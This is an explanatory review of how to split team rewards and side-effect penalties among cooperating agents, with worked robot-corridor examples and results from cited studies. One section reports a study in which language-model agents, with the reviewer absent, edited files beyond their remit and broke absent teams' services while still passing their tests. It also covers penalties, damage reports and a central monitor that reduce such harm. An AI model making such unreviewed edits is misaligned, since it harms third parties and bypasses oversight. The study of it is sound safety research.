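Designers must also choose what to compare an agent's action with. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of the particular message it sent. They instead replace one message with others the same agent might have written, then rerun the rest of the team. This gives an unbiased estimate if the system records everything that affects later agents, or draws random parts afresh. A team of two agents trained this way on mathematics problems scored 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% when both agents received the same team score. Designers could use the same approach for robots in a simulator, but not in a real warehouse, because they can't return it to an earlier state.

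*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids these reruns by fitting the team's reward with a sum of one term per agent. It uses this sum to estimate each agent's credit, including its influence on agents that act later. The paper's bound on the bias is 0 if the sum fits the true reward exactly. On science questions where four agents had to agree on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.721 with this method and 0.663 when all agents received the same team reward.

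Deshmukh and colleagues also tested a game whose reward can't be written as a sum of single-agent terms. Two agents each choose one of four actions, and they earn 1 if their choices are both even or both odd and lose 1 otherwise. On a normalised scale, the reward during training fell short of the best possible by 0.144 with single-agent terms, compared with 0.104 when both agents received the undivided reward. Adding terms for pairs of actions reduced the shortfall to 0.084 without extra evaluations of the reward.

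## What is lost when interactions do not split, and what to do then

In the even-or-odd game that Deshmukh and colleagues tested, single-agent terms worked worse than the undivided reward. A false split can give joint actions the wrong values, rank them wrongly so that the agents choose a bad one, or lack a term for some harm, which the agents then cause without any recorded penalty. Wrong values don't always lead to wrong choices, and a small average error doesn't rule out a serious unrecorded harm, so a designer has to check for each problem separately.

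### Two agents who must differ

The smallest example is the exclusive-or game. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 and earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. Two robots that meet at the mouth of a corridor face this game if exactly one of them should go in. The best additive fit is the sum of single-agent terms with the smallest average squared error. Here it gives 0.5 to all four joint actions, because each action of each agent earns 0.5 on average. The agents then have no reason to prefer either action, and if both choose at random, they earn 0.5 on average instead of 1.

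*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends beyond sums to every method in which each agent picks the action with its own highest value and these picks are supposed to form the best joint action. If agent 1 values action 1 above action 2, the method must rank (2, 1) below the best joint action, even though (2, 1) is just as good as (1, 2). The same problem arises if agent 2 prefers one action. If neither agent has a preference, the method must rank all four joint actions as equally good, although two of them earn nothing.

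The theorem rules out exact values, but inexact ones can be good enough to act on. If a method gives 1 to (1, 2), 0.99 to (2, 1) and 0 to the other two joint actions, each agent has a clear best action and the team earns the full reward. The method QPLEX can represent any function of this kind. QMIX is more restricted, because its team value may never fall when one agent's value rises. Its best fit gives 1 to one of the two good joint actions and about 0.33 to the other three. This badly undervalues the second good joint action, but agents who follow the fit still earn 1.

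### Right order, wrong values

The corridor penalty also keeps its order under a false split. Suppose the penalty is 10 whenever two or more of three robots are inside. A designer can get pair terms by testing one pair of robots at a time, or by fitting them by least squares to all eight combinations of robots:

| Robots inside | True penalty | Pair terms from pair tests | Pair terms from least squares |
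|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 12.5 |

The least-squares fit is wrong by 2.5 in every row, much less than the error of 20 that pair tests produce in the last row. It never ranks a blocked corridor as better than a clear one. But under this fit, the third robot appears to add 5 to the penalty when it adds nothing, and a robot alone in the corridor appears worse than none. Robots that use their slack to reduce this estimate would leave the corridor unused.

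The fit contains no pair interactions. When robot 3 is outside, robots 1 and 2 have an interaction of 10. When robot 3 is inside, their interaction is −10, because either of them is then enough to block the corridor. The fit averages the two values to 0, which leaves a charge of 5 per robot and a constant of −2.5. An interaction graph based on this fit would wrongly show that the robots don't interact.

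Wrong values do more damage when agents plan ahead, because they then compare one situation with another. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two steps. Agent A first chooses between a safe state, where the team earns 7 whatever it does, and a risky state, where it earns the following:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | 0 | 1 |
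| A chooses 2 | 1 | 8 |

The best additive fit for the risky state gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. It ranks the joint actions correctly, so the agents would earn 8 if they reached that state. But the estimate of 6.5 is below the 7 that the safe state gives, so agent A chooses the safe state and the team gets 7 instead of 8. The same could happen with penalties if a robot chose between two routes by comparing the estimated harm at the end of each.

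### When the best choice looks worst

Sometimes the fitted terms even rank joint actions in the wrong order. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game in which six agents earn 6 if exactly one of them acts, and 0 otherwise. The best fit with pair terms estimates the reward as 5.6 when nobody acts, 3.0 when one agent acts and 1.1 when two act. If the agents choose the joint action with the highest estimate, they all stay idle and earn nothing.

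This happens because staying idle looks good for each agent considered separately. Of the 32 combinations in which a given agent is idle, five earn the reward, each with exactly one of the other five agents acting. Only one of the 32 combinations in which the given agent acts earns it. Pair terms have the same bias, and only terms for larger groups can represent the requirement that somebody act.

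Castellini and colleagues trained small neural networks on this game and several others. Each network had one hidden layer of 16 units and learned from 100,000 joint actions chosen at random. They compared single-agent terms, terms for all pairs, terms for all triples, terms for randomly chosen groups, and one network for the whole team, and repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows how much reward the team lost by choosing the joint action with the highest estimated reward.

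| Game | Best reward | Single agents | All pairs | All triples | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio stations | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one acts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Climb | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |

In the dispersion game, the agents choose between two actions and earn more the more evenly they divide. Single-agent terms fail here, as in the exclusive-or game, because neither action is better on average. In the radio game, six islands on a grid decide whether to broadcast. A broadcast earns 2 if no neighbour is broadcasting and loses 1 if any neighbour is. An island's result can depend on four islands at once, so pair terms can't reproduce every value, but they still identify the best joint actions.

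The failures in the last two rows have different causes. In the game where exactly one agent should act, Castellini and colleagues report a mean squared error of 1.69 for pairs, the same as the exact least-squares solution. The networks had therefore learned the best possible pair terms, and more training would not have helped. Triples have the same error because the third-order part of the fit is zero in this game. Groups of four would rank "one acts" above "nobody acts", at 3.9 against 2.8, but they need 15 tables of 16 entries, or 240 numbers, for a game with only 64 joint actions.

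In the climb game, six agents each have three actions. The team earns 6 if all six choose the first action, 0 if only some do, and 3 if none do. A fit with terms for pairs of agents ranks the best joint action above the safe alternative, in which no agent chooses the first action. A fit with terms for triples does not, although triples can represent everything that pairs can. The best joint action is only one of 729, so least squares gives it very little weight. An exact triple fit has a smaller average error than the pair fit, but its estimates are −0.7 for the best joint action and 2.6 for the safe alternative. The pair fit's estimates are 3.2 and 2.1, so it leads to the better choice despite its larger average error.

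The whole-team network could represent every reward in the climb game exactly, but it failed because it was trained on each of the 729 joint actions only about 137 times and its estimates changed slowly. These results date from 2019. Larger networks with more data would probably learn these rewards easily, but they would not change the results for the pair and triple terms, which follow from arithmetic.

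### When one agent's best action depends on the others

An interaction doesn't always lead to a bad choice, as a study of maintenance planning illustrates. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) simulates systems with four components that wear out. Each component has its own agent, which can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. In one version the system fails as soon as any component fails, and in another only when all four have failed. The systems are small enough to compute a nearly optimal central plan, so the researchers could measure how much more the separate agents' decisions cost.

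| Working components needed | Average extra cost of separate agents |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.3% |
| At least one | 10.3% |

Both versions of the four-component system have interactions of every order. When the system needs all four components, it fails if any one breaks, but repairing a badly damaged component is usually right whatever the other agents do, so each agent can find its best action alone. When one working component is enough, an agent should repair only if too few others are doing so. The near-optimal plan in that case maintains two components and leaves the other two unrepaired. The best policy from one method with separate agents repaired the same two components but still cost 6.3% more, and the best policy from another maintained only one.

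Bhustali and colleagues also analysed a simplified one-step game and found that sums and QMIX-style combinations may both fail to represent the best joint action when there are spare components. Part of the 10.3% loss comes from limited information and imperfect learning rather than from a false split, and several of the tested methods don't split values at all. The separate agents still did better than the best fixed maintenance rules in the comparison.

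### Harm that no term records

For side effects, missing a harm is usually worse than exaggerating one. Pair terms can do either, depending on the shape of the penalty. Suppose one harm of 10 occurs only when every robot in the team takes part, and another harm of 10 occurs as soon as two do and doesn't grow as more join. The table shows the sum of the pair terms when all robots take part. The least-squares column again weights every combination of robots equally.

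| Robots | Harm needs all robots: pair tests | Harm needs all robots: least squares | Harm starts at two robots: pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8.8 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.9 | 60 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.4 | 150 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 450 |

Pair tests never reveal the first harm. A least-squares fit gives it a penalty in a small team, but only a tiny penalty in a team of ten, and only if the data includes the one combination in 1,024 that causes the harm. Robots that minimise their recorded penalty then have almost no reason to avoid it.

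Overestimating a penalty can shift harm onto other people. Suppose two robots already block corridor A, where the penalty is 10, and one robot is in corridor B. Robot 3 must use one of the two corridors. It would do no further harm in A, but in B it would create a second blockage and raise the true total to 20. With pair terms from pair tests, robot 3 appears to add 20 in A and only 10 in B, so it goes to B and blocks people who had a clear path. With the least-squares terms, it appears to add 5 in either corridor, so the terms don't distinguish the harmful choice from the harmless one.

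A harm can also go unrecorded because the reward leaves out the people harmed. A correct split doesn't fix this, since it only divides what the reward contains. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, created such a situation with pairs of language-model agents in a shared code repository. Each agent had its own task and could edit only its own files. A reviewer was supposed to handle changes to other people's files, but was unavailable for most of the tasks. An agent could help its partner by editing one of its own files on the partner's behalf. Some of these edits broke services belonging to teams that were not present, yet both agents could still pass all their tests.

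To test a penalty for this harm, the researchers used tasks in which the obvious edit broke another team's service but a careful edit did not. The agents earned 10 points for each test they passed. Under the penalty, both agents also lost the full 10 points for every failed test of an absent team, rather than splitting the loss, and they received a running record of their losses. In two other conditions, there was no penalty, but the agents got an automated damage report after each task. One report listed the failed tests and the changed files responsible, and the other also identified the exact change at fault.

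| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 54 |
| Report on failed tests and files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61 |
| Report that also names the exact change | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. It also reduced cooperation somewhat, as the share of agents who asked for a change and then completed their task fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. In one case, the penalty led an agent to withhold a favour that had been harmless without the penalty. In others, the agents found a safer way to help, such as adding a separate setting for the one service that needed a higher page limit instead of raising the limit for every service.

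The more detailed report reduced harm about as much as the penalty and allowed more harmless help. This suggests that part of the penalty's effect came from the information it gave agents about damage they could not see. The gap between 17 and 18 harmful favours means little with 200 tasks in each condition and only one model, GPT-6 Luna. All three measures left at least a fifth of favours harmful, so they would not be enough where a single failure is serious.

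### Larger groups and a leftover term

If the designer knows which robots interact, the simplest remedy is to put them in one group. For the corridor that three robots share, one term covering all three, with eight entries, removes the false penalties for a lone robot and for the third robot.

Adding groups is less reliable when it is unclear which agents interact. Buzzard compared a ring of pair terms with single-agent terms in a simulation where 16 boxes try to build a tower. After 1,000 steps, the average maximum height was 1.29 with pair terms and 1.26 with single-agent terms, with standard deviations of about 0.03. On two other tasks, all the methods did poorly. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) builds interactions among larger groups into the learned value function, in a form meant to be readable.

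More coordination can make a team perform worse. Researchers reported in 2010 that agents facing uncertainty sometimes earn more by acting alone, even when communication is free. They called this the team uncertainty penalty and could not fully explain it, although earlier work had pointed to the number of links in the graph. The triples in the climb game are another reason not to add groups just because they reduce the average error.

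When the harm depends mainly on how many agents take part, the designer can also keep the pair terms and add a leftover term, which is a single correction for the whole team. In the three-robot corridor, this correction is the triple's interaction of −20. In the game where exactly one agent should act, a correction that depends only on how many agents act represents the entire reward by itself.

The leftover term links every agent to every other, but choosing a joint action can still be manageable if the term depends only on a count. For ten robots in a row, variable elimination can track how many have entered so far, which multiplies the work at each step by at most 11. A general ten-robot term would require checking every joint action. If the harm depends on exactly which robots meet, a count is not enough, and the designer needs either the correct larger groups or a list of known harmful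 combinations.

### Combining terms in a non-linear way

In *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, Kang and colleagues tested their neural network for combining pair terms on a four-agent version of the game with a safe and a risky state. The safe state again pays 7. The risky state pays 0, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 or 8 when zero, one, two, three or four agents choose action B. Since the agents are interchangeable, a sum of pair terms has only three free numbers, and no choice of them matches all five rewards. The learned pair terms gave the best joint action a value of 5.89, so the team chose the safe state. The non-linear network gave it a value of 8.02, and the team chose the risky state.

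This flexibility makes it harder to choose an action, because ordinary max-sum only works when the terms are simply added together. Kang and colleagues use a network in which each hidden unit has one of two slopes, depending on its input. Once they fix the slope of every unit, the total becomes a weighted sum of pair terms, so max-sum applies. They repeat this for every combination of slopes and keep the best result. The method finds the optimum if max-sum solves each case exactly and the weights after the first layer are not negative. The number of max-sum runs doubles with each added hidden unit, from 8 runs for three units to 1,024 for ten.

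A faster version starts with one combination of slopes and moves to another only if the chosen joint action belongs to it. This version cut running time by 50–65% and found joint actions with nearly the same estimated value, though it guarantees only a local optimum. On a benchmark of coordination tasks, the non-linear method clearly outperformed ordinary pair terms. The non-linear method is less attractive for side effects, because a designer can no longer read the total as the harm in corridor A plus the harm in corridor C.

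### Learning from the undivided reward

Agents can also learn without splitting the reward. In policy-gradient learning, each agent gradually raises the probability of actions that led to a high team reward. Fu and colleagues prove that two agents with separate policies can learn an optimal solution to the exclusive-or game this way. The policies must be separate because if both agents use the same policy and choose action 1 with probability p, they choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Fu and colleagues also found that separate policies often improved results in StarCraft II and in a football simulation.

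*Action-Graph Policies* describes a similar limit for larger teams. If exactly two of five drones should climb and each climbs independently with the same probability, they succeed at most 34.6% of the time. Giving each drone its own policy would solve this case, since the same two could always climb. Fixed roles work less well when the right pair depends on information that no single drone has. The paper's method therefore gives each agent a summary of how its available actions fit with those of the others before they all choose. It succeeded in 80–95% of trials on standard coordination tasks, compared with 10–25% for other methods, but the agents have to exchange information at every step.

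Separate policies can still get stuck when several agents must change at once. This does not happen in the exclusive-or game, where one agent can always fix a bad joint action by switching alone. Bhustali and colleagues tested a two-agent climb game in which the best joint action gives a reward of 11, or 275 over 25 rounds. Two methods that use the same team-level signal to update each agent's policy separately usually settled on an action with a reward of 7, or 175 in total. Two methods that learned one policy or value function for the whole team consistently reached 275. Training a few robots in one corridor as a single agent may therefore be the best option, but doing the same for a large warehouse would bring back the exponential number of joint actions.

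### A central check on the total

A central monitor can catch harm that the subgroup terms miss. Checking one proposed joint action takes only one evaluation of the true penalty, so the robots can plan with pair terms, which take little compute, and submit their joint action to the monitor. If the true penalty is too high, the monitor makes them wait or replan. This requires a reliable simulator or penalty function and time to use it before the robots move. If the monitor can only observe harm afterwards, it can prevent a repetition but not the first blockage.

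Choudhury and colleagues have some evidence for checks made in advance. In a small test of their code repository, with 100 tasks per condition, the reviewer was available throughout. Favours fell from 54% of tasks to none, while the success rate of the agents that needed changes rose from 54% to 93%. The reviewer approved only changes that did not harm the absent teams, so the result shows the value of a nearly perfect monitor. A real monitor would make mistakes, and it must also count harm to people outside the team, or it will approve the same harmful actions as the agents.

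A monitor works well with the other remedies. For a known group of three robots, a designer could use a three-way term for everyday choices and a monitor for everything the terms leave out. If the monitor rejects many proposals, the terms need fixing.

### Signs that a split is failing

The most direct sign is a persistent gap between the observed penalty and the sum of the terms. Designers should compare penalties for single steps first, because a gap in long-run values may come from the dynamics. They should also sort the errors by the number of agents involved. In the three-robot corridor, the least-squares estimate is alternately too low and too high by 2.5 as the number of robots rises from zero to three. These errors average to zero over all eight combinations, so an overall average would hide them.

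Another sign is a fitting error that levels off above the noise. Fu and colleagues fitted QMIX, QPLEX and VDN, which adds up single-agent values, to the exclusive-or payoffs, and the error of all three stayed above zero. Repeating the same joint action in the same state shows how much of the error is noise. The rest comes from missing terms or incomplete training. If adding a term for a larger group removes it, that suggests terms were missing.

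A penalty can't be negative, so the estimate of −2.5 for an empty corridor is a warning sign. A pair term that changes greatly with the mix of data is another, because a genuine pair interaction would stay the same. In the corridor, the estimated pair interaction is 10 if the records never include all three robots and 0 if they include every combination equally often.

Designers should pay particular attention to the joint actions that agents choose, because agents seek out actions that the estimates overvalue. In the six-agent game, the estimated return for staying idle is 5.6, but the team receives 0 every time. Kang and colleagues compared their non-linear method's estimates with the actual returns and found them within 20% in every case they tested. For penalties, the equivalent problem is a joint action that keeps causing harm despite a low estimated penalty.

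None of these comparisons can reveal a harm that the observed penalty leaves out. To find such a harm, designers need reports from people who share the building with the robots but have no part in their task, or tests like the absent teams' tests in the code repository.
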